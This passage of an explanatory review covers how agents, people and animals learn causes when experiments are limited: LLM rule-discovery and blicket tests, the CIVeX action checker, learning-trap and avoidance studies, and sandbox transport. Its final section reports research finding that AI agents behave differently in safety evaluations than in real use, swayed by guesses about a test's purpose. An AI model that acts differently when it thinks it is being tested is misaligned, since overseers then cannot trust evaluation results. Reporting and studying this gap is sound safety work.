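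Both models are older than most of those in *Causal Discovery Bench*, so GPT-5.4's low scores are weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra was much better at choosing experiments than Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Tests that can't prove the agent wrong

An agent can also narrow its own experience by choosing experiments likely to confirm what it believes. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts a well-known psychology experiment to measure this habit. The agent sees three numbers, such as 2, 4 and 6, that fit a hidden rule. It proposes other sets of three, learns whether each one fits, and tries to guess the rule.

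Suppose the rule is "any increasing numbers" and the player guesses "even numbers that go up by two". Trying 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24 gives two more correct predictions without showing that the guess is wrong. Trying 1, 2, 3 would refute it immediately. The player is like the agents in the maze, which never saw their route vary independently of the starting signal, but the player chooses each test deliberately.

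Jhaveri and colleagues tested eight models, three of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of eleven versions. Every version tended to propose numbers that fitted its current guess at the rule. The versions that tried to refute their guesses more often found the rule more often. Success rates ranged from 6% for the smallest model without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

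The researchers then gave the models instructions that psychologists had developed for people. One instruction is to pick a property of the last test and try the opposite. Another is to give two rules, one for the numbers that fit and one for those that don't. Among the six versions that reason step by step, these instructions raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. The results for the others were mixed.

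A test that fits the player's guess can still be useful, because it can refute the guess. If the player guesses "increasing numbers" and the rule is "increasing even numbers", then 1, 2, 3 fits the guess but breaks the rule, which shows that the guess is wrong. Jhaveri and colleagues note this objection and explain that the rules in their game are mostly broad, so tests that fit a narrow guess rarely show that it is wrong.

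The results were similar in the blicket task, which psychologists designed to study causal learning in children. The player places objects on a machine to find out which ones switch it on, and whether one is enough or several are needed together. Telling the model to try opposites raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 57% to 86%, but raised that of a similar model, QwQ-32B, only from 80% to 82%.

Training can make the habit of trying opposites more lasting. The researchers trained Qwen3 models on answers the models had given in the number game when instructed to try opposites. The trained models then did better in the blicket task without the instruction, though not as well as untrained models that received it. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how strong the habit is in newer ones.

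### Stopping one test too early

In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved the ordinary blicket task every time. Alderete and colleagues then made the task harder by changing the rule without warning. At first, the machine switches on only when two particular objects are present together. After it has switched on three times, a different object switches it on by itself and the old pair stops working.

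The model gave the right answer in 96 of 110 games, but in 17 of those it answered before the rule had changed. In 12 of the 14 failures, the machine had switched on exactly three times. The rule had just changed, but the model had settled on an answer and stopped before seeing any sign of the change. In the 81 games where it continued until the machine had switched on at least once more, it found the new rule 79 times.

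These failures are a poor measure of the model's reasoning, since it had no evidence of a change when it stopped. But they show how a limit on experiments can leave an agent with an outdated belief. If a safety limit had allowed the machine to switch on only three times, even a perfect reasoner would have had no successful result under the new rule to learn from.

Alderete and colleagues tried to reduce the problem with a fixed sequence of phases for exploring, testing and checking, plus a second model that monitors for signs that the rule has changed. The full system succeeded in 98 of 110 games, which is too close to 96 to show a benefit. With the phases alone, the model succeeded in only 85, mostly because it stopped at the third activation more often. But the full system had an advantage in a version with a more complicated second rule, where the player had to find three objects that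 only work together.

### Checking an action before carrying it out

An agent that manages a real database or server can't test every action freely. *CIVeX* (May 2026) checks each action that a language model proposes and decides whether the available evidence justifies it. Somebody has to supply a causal graph of the system, including any hidden common causes. The check then follows four rules:

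1. Let the action through if it only reads or calculates something. Reject it if it is malformed or belongs to a forbidden type.
2. For any other action, use the graph to decide whether its effect is identifiable from the records by back-door or front-door adjustment.
3. If the effect is identifiable, calculate a low estimate of the benefit. Execute the action if this estimate is at least zero and the cost is acceptable. Otherwise, reject it.
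4. If the effect isn't identifiable, run an experiment, provided that the action is reversible and cheap enough. Otherwise, abstain.

In the example included with *CIVeX*, an agent proposes adding an index to a database table, which can make searches faster. Busy tables are more likely to have an index, and how busy a table is also affects its speed. The graph therefore includes the numbers of searches and changes as common causes, and the records contain both. After adjusting for them, *CIVeX* estimates that the index saves 3.10 milliseconds, with a low estimate of 2.85. The cost is 0.05 and the limit is 0.5, so the system approves the action.

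If the graph also showed a hidden cause of both indexing and speed, the same figures would no longer justify the action. *CIVeX* would request an experiment, because adding an index takes few resources and is easy to undo. It would apply the rules again once it had the results.

*CIVeX* checks whether the records are enough to answer the question before it relies on a low estimate, which the pessimist that opened the valve did not do.

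### What the guarantee covers

*CIVeX* includes a proof that the probability of approving a harmful action is at most α, which is 5% in the tests. This limits the share of all proposed actions that are both approved and harmful, but the summary of the work describes it as a limit on the chance that each approved action is harmful. If the system approves only 10 out of 100 proposals, 5 of those 10 could be harmful without breaking the guarantee.

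The proof also assumes that the graph is correct. Suppose somebody uses *CIVeX* to evaluate opening the factory's valve but supplies a graph that omits machine health. It would calculate a benefit of 36 points from the thousand recorded runs, with a low estimate of about 31, and approve an action that achieves nothing. If the graph included this hidden cause, *CIVeX* would detect that the records can't determine the valve's effect. It would then abstain, because a burst pipe can't be undone.

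*CIVeX* tested some incorrect graphs by marking known common causes as hidden. This error makes the system more cautious. The system still approved no harmful actions, but the share of proposals that it correctly approved fell from 32% to 18%. The test didn't include the more dangerous error of leaving out a hidden cause altogether.

### Results with and without experiments

The main tests use 1,890 simulated decisions about databases, servers and similar systems. In about half of them, the action is harmful. In the harder version, strong hidden causes make harmful actions look helpful and vice versa. An agent earns points for carrying out helpful actions and refusing harmful ones. It loses points for carrying out harmful actions, and fewer points for refusing helpful ones. An agent that refuses every action therefore gets a positive score.

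| Method | Harmful approvals, moderate confounding | Score | Harmful approvals, strong confounding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the true effects | 0% | 2.90 | 0% | 2.76 |
| *CIVeX* | 0% | 2.29 | 0% | 2.23 |
| *CIVeX* without experiments | 0% | 2.04 | 0% | 0.99 |
| Always abstains | 0% | 1.43 | 0% | 0.99 |
| Follows the pattern in the records | 0% | 2.90 | 28.3% | −0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.2% | 2.28 | 0% | 1.65 |
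| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.3% | 2.08 | 1.0% | 1.82 |

Following the pattern in the records works perfectly when confounding is moderate, because the choice that looks better is better. Caution has only drawbacks in that case. With strong confounding, following the pattern means approving a harmful action in more than a quarter of all cases.

The results for *CIVeX* without experiments show how banning them would affect performance. With moderate confounding, the system still learns a good deal from the records and scores higher than an agent that always abstains. With strong confounding, it can't identify any of the effects, so it scores the same as that agent because it refuses every action, which avoids all the false levers but also misses the real ones. The whole improvement from 0.99 to 2.23 comes from experiments.

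That improvement is probably larger than a real system would achieve. The simulated experiments are ideal randomized trials, and the scores don't include a realistic penalty for running them. A real experiment on a server might give noisy results or do harm before anyone could reverse it.

The two Claude models received the same graph and statistical summaries as *CIVeX* and were told to reason step by step and abstain when in doubt. Opus 4.7 nearly matched *CIVeX* under moderate confounding. Under strong confounding, it approved no harmful actions but often abstained where *CIVeX* would have run a useful experiment. Sonnet 4.6 still approved a few harmful actions. Newer models might do better, but only a fixed procedure is certain to apply the rules every time.

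*CIVeX* also did well on a standard infant health dataset with real descriptions of the children but simulated outcomes. It approved a harmful treatment in 0.13% of cases, compared with 6.5% for always giving the treatment.

The only test on records from a working business used 48 products from an online clothes shop, and the task was to approve those with above-average click rates. *CIVeX* approved no below-average products, while half of the products approved on a simple reading of the click rates were below average. But both methods made 56.2% of their decisions correctly. These percentages imply that 27 products were below average and that *CIVeX* made 27 correct decisions. Its correct decisions were therefore all refusals of below-average products, so it approved none of the good ones and did no better on this test than always abstaining.

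## Experiments with people and animals that avoid risky options

People who avoid something after a bad experience may never find out whether they were right, as happened with *CIVeX* when it refused all the clothes shop's products. Psychologists can test whether this preserves false beliefs, because the experimenter knows the truth and can tell one group what they missed. In most of these experiments, participants were free to choose the risky options but avoided them so as not to lose money, stickers or points.

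### The hot stove effect

Mark Twain wrote of a cat that sits on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoids cold ones too. In 2001 Jerker Denrell and James March called the same pattern in people and organizations the "hot stove effect". A bad experience with something makes people avoid it, which prevents the experiences that would correct their bad impression.

Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, give the example of a lecture series that is usually good. A newcomer who happens to hear a boring talk may never return, and so may always believe the series is boring. Someone who overrates a boring series keeps attending and soon learns the truth. The effect therefore mostly causes people to miss actions that work, like the rule that made an agent abandon the better action after a few early failures.

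Researchers have used the hot stove effect to explain why people and animals avoid risk and novelty, but the effect has been surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory with a single uncertain option. One reason may be that people value information. In Rich and Gureckis's experiment, participants who could learn about things only by trying them tried more at the start than participants who learned the results whether or not they tried them.

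### A rule with two features

Rich and Gureckis looked for a version of the effect that doesn't depend on bad luck. They asked 101 people to play beekeepers who meet each of 16 varieties of cartoon bee four times. The bees differ in four features, two of which determine which bees are dangerous. Harvesting honey from a friendly bee earns 2 cents, harvesting from a dangerous one costs 10 cents, and avoiding a bee earns nothing.

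Suppose that only bees with both spots and antennae sting. A player who gets stung by one may decide that spots are the problem:

| Bee | Result of harvesting | Player who avoids all spots | Player who knows the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spots and antennae | Sting | Avoids | Avoids |
| Spots, no antennae | Honey | Avoids | Harvests |
| Stripes and antennae | Honey | Harvests | Harvests |
| Stripes, no antennae | Honey | Harvests | Harvests |

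The player who avoids all spotted bees never gets stung and doesn't know about the third of the available honey they are missing, so nothing seems wrong. Testing the belief also looks unprofitable, because only half of the spotted bees are friendly and harvesting from one at random loses 4 cents on average. Harvesting from spotted bees is profitable only for a player who also looks at the antennae.

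One group of players saw results only for the bees they harvested, while the other also saw what would have happened with the bees they avoided. In a final test without feedback, the group with full feedback made the right choice 81.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% for the other group. The lower score didn't just reflect more random errors, since on average 83% of the choices made by players with less feedback fitted a one-feature rule, compared with 74% in the full-feedback group. (Someone who follows the true rule perfectly would score 75% on this measure.) The players with less feedback also estimated that more hives had dangerous bees (36%, compared with 28% in the other group), though that difference could be due to chance. The true figure was 25%.

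Full feedback didn't significantly increase earnings in the test, partly because a few players in that group harvested from nearly every bee and earned less as a result.

*The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) calls such a stable false belief a learning trap and reports that the effect is robust. *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2024) reports that about 45% of the 2018 participants settled on a one-feature rule and only about 20% learned the two-feature rule. Participants counted as following a rule if it fit at least 30 of their 32 test decisions, and the rest did not meet this threshold for either rule.

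The trap has also been hard to prevent. *Overcoming Learning Traps Through Social Learning* (Hayes, Young and colleagues, 2025) lists several remedies that Rich and Gureckis tried in 2018, including giving each item unique features, making the outcomes less predictable and hiding some of the features. These either left the trap as common as before or made it harder to learn anything. In another experiment the paper describes, fewer than 5% of people who fell into the trap early escaped during extensive further practice.

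These are missed levers, because the players could have collected more honey by harvesting from bees they avoided. They avoided those bees because of a mistaken belief about a correlate of stings. In their experience, spots go with stings, but a spotted bee without antennae is harmless.

### Missing feedback or narrow attention

The trap may come from missing feedback, but it may also come from people's habit of attending to as few features as possible. Rich and Gureckis used a computer model of how people learn categories to separate the two. They ran five versions a thousand times each:

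| Feedback | Does attention shift towards useful features? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only on items it approached | Yes | Kept avoiding some good items |
| On every item | Yes | Quickly reached the best score |
| Only on items it approached | No | Came close to the best score, but more slowly |
| On every item | No | Did poorly, avoiding too many good items |
| On randomly chosen items, as often as in the first row | Yes | No lasting bias |

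The model falls into the trap only when both causes are present. Selective attention even helps when the model gets feedback on every item. The amount of feedback doesn't explain the trap, because the learner in the last row gets the same amount about randomly chosen items and doesn't fall into it. Some of that feedback concerns items it would have avoided.

Experiments with people also support a role for attention. In *The role of attentional processes in the emergence and prevention of learning traps*, 324 people did a similar task in two experiments while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Those who fell into the trap narrowed their gaze to a single feature. In the second experiment, the researchers varied how noticeable the features were and found evidence that selective attention helps cause the trap.

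Full feedback therefore doesn't fully solve the problem, because an agent that sees everything it missed may still ignore the evidence that would correct its mistake. Even among Rich and Gureckis's players who learned about every bee, only 40% could name the two features that mattered, compared with 23% of the others.

### Children who pay to find out

In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task*, Liquin and Gopnik (2022) gave children and adults a version of the task with a machine and 16 wooden blocks. The blocks have spots or stripes, in black or white. Three of the four combinations are "zaffs", which make the machine show a happy face and earn a sticker. The fourth makes it show a sad face and takes away two stickers. Putting a block away unused has no effect. Children start with four stickers. Adults played online and start with four stars,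 worth 2 cents each, in place of stickers.

Adults fell into the trap here too. Of 42 adults in the first study, 10% learned the two-feature rule and 69% used a one-feature rule. Liquin and Gopnik then compared 64 children with 45 new adults, and asked them to guess what each of the first four blocks would do before seeing the result:

| Age | Zaffs tried | Chance of trying a block they expected to be bad | Stickers or stars at the end |
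|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 89% | 76% | 8.75 |
| 6–7 | 77% | 29% | 10.53 |
| Adults | 70% | 6% | 11.16 |

The children came to understand the machine better than the adults did. The odds of giving the two-feature rule instead of a one-feature rule were about ten times as high for the youngest children as for adults, and about three times as high for the older children. These ratios are imprecise, and the one for the youngest could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 37. Children of both ages were clearly better than adults at judging the kinds of block they had played with, but not clearly better at judging blocks of a new colour.

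The youngest children earned about 2.4 fewer stickers than the adults. The older children learned more than the adults while earning about as many stickers.

Better knowledge didn't lead to more stickers within 16 blocks, and it might not have done so later. For every four blocks, someone who follows the true rule gains three stickers, and someone who follows a one-feature rule gains two. Someone who tries every block gains one, because the bad block cancels out two of the good ones. A child who was 2.4 stickers behind an adult with a one-feature rule would need about ten more blocks to catch up, if the child stopped testing and followed the true rule. A child who kept testing every block would fall further behind.

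The children explored because they were much more willing than the adults to try a block they expected to be bad, not because they were more optimistic. Their early guesses were similar to the adults', and nearly all of them knew that a bad block would lose them two stickers. At every age, people who tried more blocks were more likely to learn the rule. The tests that mattered were those of the good blocks that shared one feature with the bad one. Once Liquin and Gopnik took the number of blocks tried into account, age made no further difference.

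That is only a correlation, so Liquin and Gopnik also controlled the evidence. They randomly assigned 64 children aged 4 and 5 and 70 adults to see either all four kinds of block on the machine, as a typical child would, or only three kinds, as a typical adult would. These are the shares that then gave the two-feature rule:

| Evidence | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds of block | 59% | 43% |
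| Three kinds of block | 16% | 6% |

This is the best evidence from these studies that missing experience causes the false belief. Most people who saw three kinds of block chose the simpler rule, which wasn't bad reasoning because both rules fitted what they had seen. Children did somewhat better than adults in both rows. The difference could be due to chance, but it could also reflect a small effect of children's broader attention.

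Children also explored for reasons other than gathering information. Even after an experimenter had explained and demonstrated the rule, children put 57% of the bad blocks on the machine, while adults put 7% on it. Liquin and Gopnik suggest that children may enjoy making the machine react. This enjoyment can protect them from a learning trap, but it also leads them to make more mistakes, which is a serious drawback when mistakes do real harm.

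Young children also keep experimenting when tests carry no penalty. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), Kosoy, Liu and colleagues let 85 children aged 4 and 5 play with an online version of the blicket machine, which has also been used to test language models. The children switched it on in less than half a minute on average, but kept playing for several minutes in total. Those who had seen that such machines can work in two different ways tried about 5.4 of the seven possible combinations of objects, compared with 3.8 for the others. However, the experimenter asked the children after their first success whether they wanted to try something else, which may have encouraged them to continue.

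### Protective acts that nobody leaves out

When someone wrongly believes that an action causes an outcome, disappointing results usually correct the belief. Actions meant to prevent harm are an exception, because success means that nothing happens. Someone who always carries anxiety pills and has no panic attack may conclude that carrying the pills prevented one. They could find out only by leaving the pills at home, because so far they have only experienced carrying the pills and staying safe together.

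Psychologists study protective acts with fear conditioning, in which a harmless signal comes to cause fear because a shock follows it. If the signal then appears repeatedly without the shock, the fear fades, which psychologists call extinction. A protective act can prevent extinction, because the person credits the act for the absence of a shock. Therapists who treat anxiety therefore often ask patients to face what they fear without their usual precautions.

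*Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans* (2015) tested what happens to a protective act after the fear has faded. In the first of its two experiments, 20 people watched a lamp on a screen. A blue light meant that an unpleasant electric shock was coming, and a yellow light meant that none was. The experiment then went through these steps:

1. The experimenters added a red button that cancelled the shock if a participant clicked it during the blue light. People learned to click, and rated the blue light as less and less dangerous.
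2. They removed the button and secretly switched off the shocks. Ratings of danger jumped back to their original level, then fell as the blue light appeared 8 or 12 times without a shock.
3. They brought back the button but not the shocks. People started clicking again, though less than before.
4. They removed the button once more, and people again rated the blue light as more dangerous.

The button worked in step 1 but did nothing by step 3. Clicking it again wasn't necessarily irrational, since clicking had no penalty and the button's return might have meant that the shocks were back too. The last step is more informative because participants had already seen the blue light many times without the button or a shock, yet losing the button still made them feel less safe.

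Some participants also clicked during the yellow light, even though it never led to a shock. More anxious participants did this more often, and their unnecessary clicking fell the most after the period without a button. This fits the idea that people stop relying on a useless precaution after having to do without it, but the evidence is a correlation in a small group.

In the second experiment, the researchers left the button visible but told people not to click it. This reduced later clicking more than removing the button did, possibly because people could see that the button was there and that they were safe without using it.

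### When avoidance has a price

People lose nothing by clicking a button, so they have little reason to stop. Animal experiments suggest that a precaution sometimes persists even when it means giving something up. *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans* describes a 2015 experiment in which hungry rats could either press a lever for food or stand on a platform that protected them from shocks, but not both. Researchers removed the platform and switched off the shocks until the rats' fear had faded. When they put the platform back, the rats started using it again, although this meant losing food.

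In 2024, researchers used the same kind of platform to test whether a history of avoidance slows later learning. They paired each male rat that could use the platform with a control rat that couldn't. The control received a shock whenever its partner did, so both experienced the same warning tones and shocks, but only the partner could prevent the shocks. The researchers then played the tone without shocks.

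In three experiments, rats that had been able to avoid shocks by moving onto a platform lost their fear about as quickly as the controls, whether or not the platform was still available. When it was, the rats used it much less after a single session without shocks. In earlier studies, about a quarter of rats kept avoiding after extinction, but in these experiments none did after four days of extinction, and 2 out of 11 did after a shorter period. With only about a dozen rats per group, the experiments could have missed a modest harmful effect.

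The researchers suggest that the result occurred because staying safe meant going without food. A hungry rat on a platform has a reason to step off, and when it does, it discovers that the tone no longer leads to a shock. But all their rats had to give up food to stay safe, so the experiments can't show whether avoidance would have been worse if it hadn't required this. Comparing the rats with the people who clicked a button doesn't settle this either, because the species and procedures differ.

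Losing something by being cautious also can't be the whole explanation, since the trapped beekeepers lose a third of their honey and still avoid the bees. Perhaps the difference is that the rats have already learned that the lever produces food, whereas the beekeepers don't know that the bees they avoid would give them honey. If so, a loss from caution corrects a false lever only when the agent can see the loss, and it does little to help the agent discover a missed lever whose benefits it has never experienced.

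### Watching someone else choose

Someone who is afraid to try an option may learn from a person who isn't. Budiono and colleagues let players in the bee task see a partner's choices but not the results. A trapped player can learn from a partner who knows the true rule. In principle, the player can also learn from a partner trapped by the other one-feature rule, because that partner harvests from the friendly bees that the player avoids.

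Their first experiment paired 176 real people, but only seven trapped players happened to get a partner who knew the rule, and one of the seven escaped. This was too few to show an effect. The next two experiments therefore used computer-controlled partners. In the last one, players also read a description of their partner's rule. Hayes and colleagues ran two similar experiments with 324 people, who watched 32 choices in a row before returning to the task. The table shows how many trapped players went on to learn the true rule:

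| Experiment | Partner used the true rule | Partner used the other one-feature rule |
|---|---|---|
| Budiono and colleagues, choices only | About 33% | Under 10% |
| Budiono and colleagues, choices and a written rule | 80% | Over 30% |
| Hayes and colleagues, choices only | Nearly 40% | About 30% |

In the last two experiments of *Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2025), none of the trapped players who continued alone learned the true rule, so even a third learning it is an improvement. But most players who only watched a partner stayed trapped. Budiono and colleagues reached the same conclusion after their five experiments. They found that a major obstacle was working out the partner's rule from the partner's choices, which is why the written descriptions helped.

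A partner with a different false rule was less helpful, though the two teams disagree about how much less. Hayes and colleagues think their players learned more because it is easier to recognize a rule from a block of choices than from one choice at a time. Their task was also easier because it had three features instead of four and a penalty of three points for a sting instead of five. In Budiono and colleagues' last experiment, more than 15% of the players who read the other one-feature rule swapped their false rule for it, although their own experience showed that some of the bees to be avoided under that rule were friendly.

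Hayes and colleagues report that people who had already learned the true rule were hardly affected by watching someone use a worse one. They had already harvested from those bees and knew what they would get.

Watching a partner helped the trapped players by encouraging them to experiment. In Hayes and colleagues' first experiment, those who had watched a partner with the true rule later harvested from 64% of bees, compared with 50% for those whose partner shared their own rule. The partner's choices suggested which bees might be worth trying, but the players still had to try them to learn whether they were friendly. If a safety rule had forbidden those bees, watching could have led a player to suspect they were friendly, but the player couldn't have confirmed it without seeing the partner's results.

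## Experiments in sandboxes and other stand-ins

A beekeeper who isn't allowed near spotted bees could practise on a simulated hive without anyone getting stung, but could learn which bees are dangerous only if the programmer already knew. A sandbox is a simulated or isolated environment in which actions don't reach the real system, such as a computer simulation, a testbed like Hammar and colleagues' 5G network, or a copy of a database with no outside connection. An agent can set any variable there as often as it likes, so it measures causal effects in the sandbox. Setting the same variable in the real system changes the outcome only if the same mechanism operates there, and the size of the effect may still differ.

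### Reweighting results from a different mix

A sandbox can work exactly like the real system and still contain a different mix of cases. Suppose an engineer tests a new kind of valve in a hall where burst pipes do no damage. Most machines in the hall are new, while most machines in the factory are worn. The engineer sets the valve by coin flip and gets these rates of good output:

| Machine | Valve closed | Valve open | Share of machines in the hall | Share of machines in the factory |
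|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 80% | 90% | 80% | 30% |
| Worn | 60% | 40% | 20% | 70% |

Across the whole hall, output is good in 80% of runs with the valve open and 76% with it closed, so opening it looks like a small improvement. With the factory's mix of machines, the figures are

P\*(good | do(open)) = 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.55

P\*(good | do(closed)) = 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.66

Opening the valve in the factory would therefore lower good output by 11 points. The experiment in the hall was sound, but its average applies only there.

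This calculation uses the transport formula of Pearl and Bareinboim. If Z is the feature that differs between the settings and an asterisk marks the real system, then

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z), summed over the values z

The first factor comes from the sandbox and the second from the real system. The formula is useful where safety rules forbid real experiments, because an agent that is not allowed to touch the factory's valves can still count the worn machines there.

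To check whether the formula applies, Pearl and Bareinboim add a marker to the causal graph for each variable whose mechanism may differ between the two settings. The reweighting is correct if the markers don't help predict the outcome once the experimenter has set X and knows Z. In the example, a worn machine in the hall must respond to the valve the same way as a worn machine in the factory. The valve also must not change the feature used for weighting. Pressure would be unsuitable if opening the valve raised it, because the factory's usual pressures would give the wrong weights for runs with the valve open.

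The sandbox also has to include every kind of case that matters. If the hall had no worn machines, the engineer would know only that opening the valve adds 10 points on new ones. The effect across the factory could then be anywhere from −67 to +73 points.

### A mechanism the sandbox lacks or gets wrong

No choice of weights can add a mechanism that the sandbox lacks. If a simulator calculates output but doesn't model the pipes, none of its runs will include a burst pipe. The average estimated risk of a burst will then be zero, whatever mix of machines the engineer assumes.

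A simulator can also turn a correlate into a cause. Suppose a programmer builds one from the thousand factory runs described at the start, in which the valve had no effect and nobody recorded the machine's health. The simulator produces good output 78% of the time with the valve open and 42% with it closed. An agent can run a million perfectly randomized experiments inside it and will measure an effect of 36 percentage points. Those experiments have no confounding, but the effect they measure exists only because the programmer mistook a correlation for a mechanism and built it into the simulator.

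Keeping the real valve closed would reveal this error, as it did with the misleading record, because output would be good 60% of the time rather than 42%. But it still wouldn't show what happens when the valve is open.

### What good performance in many conditions implies

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove, roughly, that an agent that performs well in many different conditions has learned the causes in its environment. They consider an agent that makes one decision, and they vary the environment through "local interventions". A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as fixing its value or adding 2 to it. They also allow random mixtures of these changes.

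They prove that for almost all such problems, anyone who knew the agent's best policy under every mixture could work out, from those policies alone, the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables upstream of the agent's goal. An agent that always chooses optimally must therefore have learned this causal information in some form. The exceptions are finely tuned problems, such as those where a variable affects only how much the results vary and not their average.

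The proof finds the mixtures at which the best decision changes. Suppose an inspector bets on whether each run of the original factory machine will have good output. Somebody sets the valve open and then spoils the output with probability p. Output is otherwise good 60% of the time, so the inspector should stop betting on good output when p exceeds 1/6, where the chance of good output is 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5. An inspector who believes the misleading 78% figure will keep betting on good output until p reaches about 36%. We can therefore infer what the inspector believes an open valve does from the value of p at which the bet changes. If the bet changes at the same value when somebody sets the valve closed, the inspector must know that the valve has no effect.

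Real agents aren't perfect, so Richens and Everitt also cover agents whose expected reward falls short of the best possible by at most δ. An approximate causal model can be recovered from these agents' policies, with errors that grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. The recovered graph may leave out arrows for weak causal effects. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with a small shortfall.

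A policy trained in one simulator has shown good performance only under that simulator's conditions. If nobody interferes with the factory and the inspector sees only the valve, the best strategy is to bet on good output when the valve is open and bad output when it is closed. This strategy wins 68% of the time, and more training in the same conditions would not change it. If somebody then starts setting the valve by coin flip, the strategy wins only 50% of the time, while always betting on good output wins 60%.

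Developers often vary a simulator's settings during training to make a policy more robust, but this helps only with the variables they include. The theorem requires good performance under changes to all the relevant variables, including common causes that the agent can't observe. If the simulator leaves out machine health, the developers can't vary it, and even an agent with a perfect causal model of the simulator would be wrong about the factory.

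Another important limit of the theorem is its assumption that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. It covers the inspector but not an operator who opens a valve. The theorem is therefore only suggestive for the agents in most of the experiments described so far.

### A robot with a simulated graph and real measurements

One way to use a simulator is to keep only the causal graph and measure everything else in reality. Castri, Beraldo and Bellotto (2026), in *A Practical Causal Framework for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, tried this with a wheeled robot that has to cross crowded rooms. The procedure was as follows:

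1. Record an hour of simulated driving in each of two conference scenes, a poster session and a buffet.
2. Use independence tests to learn a causal graph from these data. In the graph, time and place affect how crowded a spot is, crowds and obstacles affect the robot's speed, and speed affects how fast the battery drains.
3. Observe the real rooms for two minutes per scene and recalculate all the probabilities, leaving the arrows as they are.
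4. Plan routes that avoid the predicted crowds.

The transport formula uses the effect sizes measured in the sandbox, whereas with this method the robot keeps only the graph of which variables affect which, learned in the simulator. Castri and colleagues estimate that learning the graph from real data would have taken about two hours of recording.

In the real rooms, the robot reached every waypoint on its route in both scenes. A standard shortest-path planner reached 3 of 9 in the first scene and 2 of 6 in the second before crowds stopped it. The robot's routes were 37 and 31 metres long, compared with 21 and 19 metres for the planned shortest paths.

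These figures appear to come from a single run of each planner in each scene, and Castri and colleagues leave repeated trials for later. The 20 people in the rooms were volunteers told to form queues and gather around mock food stations, which made the real scenes resemble the simulated ones. The rival planner also ignored crowds. A planner with a simple map of the usual crowded spots might have done as well without a causal graph.

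The study tested causal reasoning only in simulation. Obstacles make the robot change speed and use more battery, so they confound the relationship between the two. Castri and colleagues predicted battery use at top speed twice, once from the runs in which the robot happened to drive fast and once with an adjustment for obstacles. The adjusted predictions were more accurate whether obstacles appeared 10% of the time or 50%. In the real rooms, the runs were too short to drain the battery noticeably.

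The robot experiment also didn't test whether the graph was right in reality. The learned graph matched what the researchers expected, but their simulator already made battery use depend on speed and obstacles. They cite earlier work in a more limited setting, where graphs learned separately in simulation and reality were consistent. Two minutes of new measurements can correct a wrong probability but can't add a missing variable. The researchers acknowledge that an unmodelled factor such as battery temperature, or people deliberately blocking the robot, would require learning the structure again.

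### Random actions that are safe only in simulation

A simulator lets researchers add random actions to demonstrations, which would be dangerous in many real systems. Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, did this for tasks in which several agents coordinate. Their example is a self-driving car that learns to accelerate when the car beside it moves. The real reason to accelerate is the green light, which the other driver is also responding to.

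In the demonstrations, each agent follows an expert policy with probability 1 − σ and acts at random with probability σ. The learner uses the recordings to predict how the environment will respond to any combination of actions. The random actions let it distinguish the environment's responses from the agents' plans, which it couldn't do if σ were zero.

Ghosh and colleagues trained models for three tasks: opening two doors in order, moving to a goal without colliding, and passing another agent in a narrow corridor. They tested each model's predictions on agents that behaved very differently from the experts. The errors fell steadily as σ increased, by a factor of up to a hundred in the navigation task. Adding more demonstrations at the same σ made little difference.

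The random actions also mattered more than the causal graph. Across 1,240 trained models, those with more accurate graphs made better predictions, but this correlation disappeared when the researchers compared models with the same σ, because more random actions had improved both the graphs and the predictions. A model without a graph did as well as one with a graph when it could see the whole environment. A correct graph helped when the agents could see only part of the environment or when the layout changed, but a corrupted graph was worse than none.

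Random actions provide information less efficiently as the number of agents grows. If four agents each act at random 10% of the time, all four do so together in only one step in 10,000. Under the researchers' error bound, the number of demonstrations required therefore grows exponentially with the number of agents.

They also tried the models in seven altered environments, and conclude that models transfer well only if the underlying mechanisms stay the same and randomness stays moderate. But in a version of the door task with reversed dynamics, a model's median error fell to about a sixth of its usual level, which is hard to reconcile with the first condition. In another test, a door opened three steps after an agent pressed the switch. A learner that looked back fewer than three steps found none of this mechanism, while one that looked back three or more found about 60% of it.

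All these environments were simulated, so the study measures transfer from one simulation to another. Ghosh and colleagues advise against adding uniformly random actions to real systems without a separate safety layer, since a failure could do real damage. They treat reducing the number of random actions as a matter of both safety and efficiency. Their method still leaves a conflict between learning and safety, because a developer needs either a faithful simulator or permission to take some random actions in the real world.

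### When the agent recognizes a test

Unlike valves, language model agents can notice that they are in a test and act differently. The *CIVeX* tests, for example, used simulated decisions, and a model may make other choices on a company's server.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, measured this difference for six models at OpenAI. They compared the agents' success rates in safety evaluations with those in similar situations in real use, looking at long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the evaluations, and the gaps were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about what the evaluation was testing.

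That was only a correlation, so Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the agent. Telling it that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its success rate. Telling it the purpose of the evaluation changed the rate substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was incorrect. In this setting, the agent's belief about what the test was for affected how often it succeeded.

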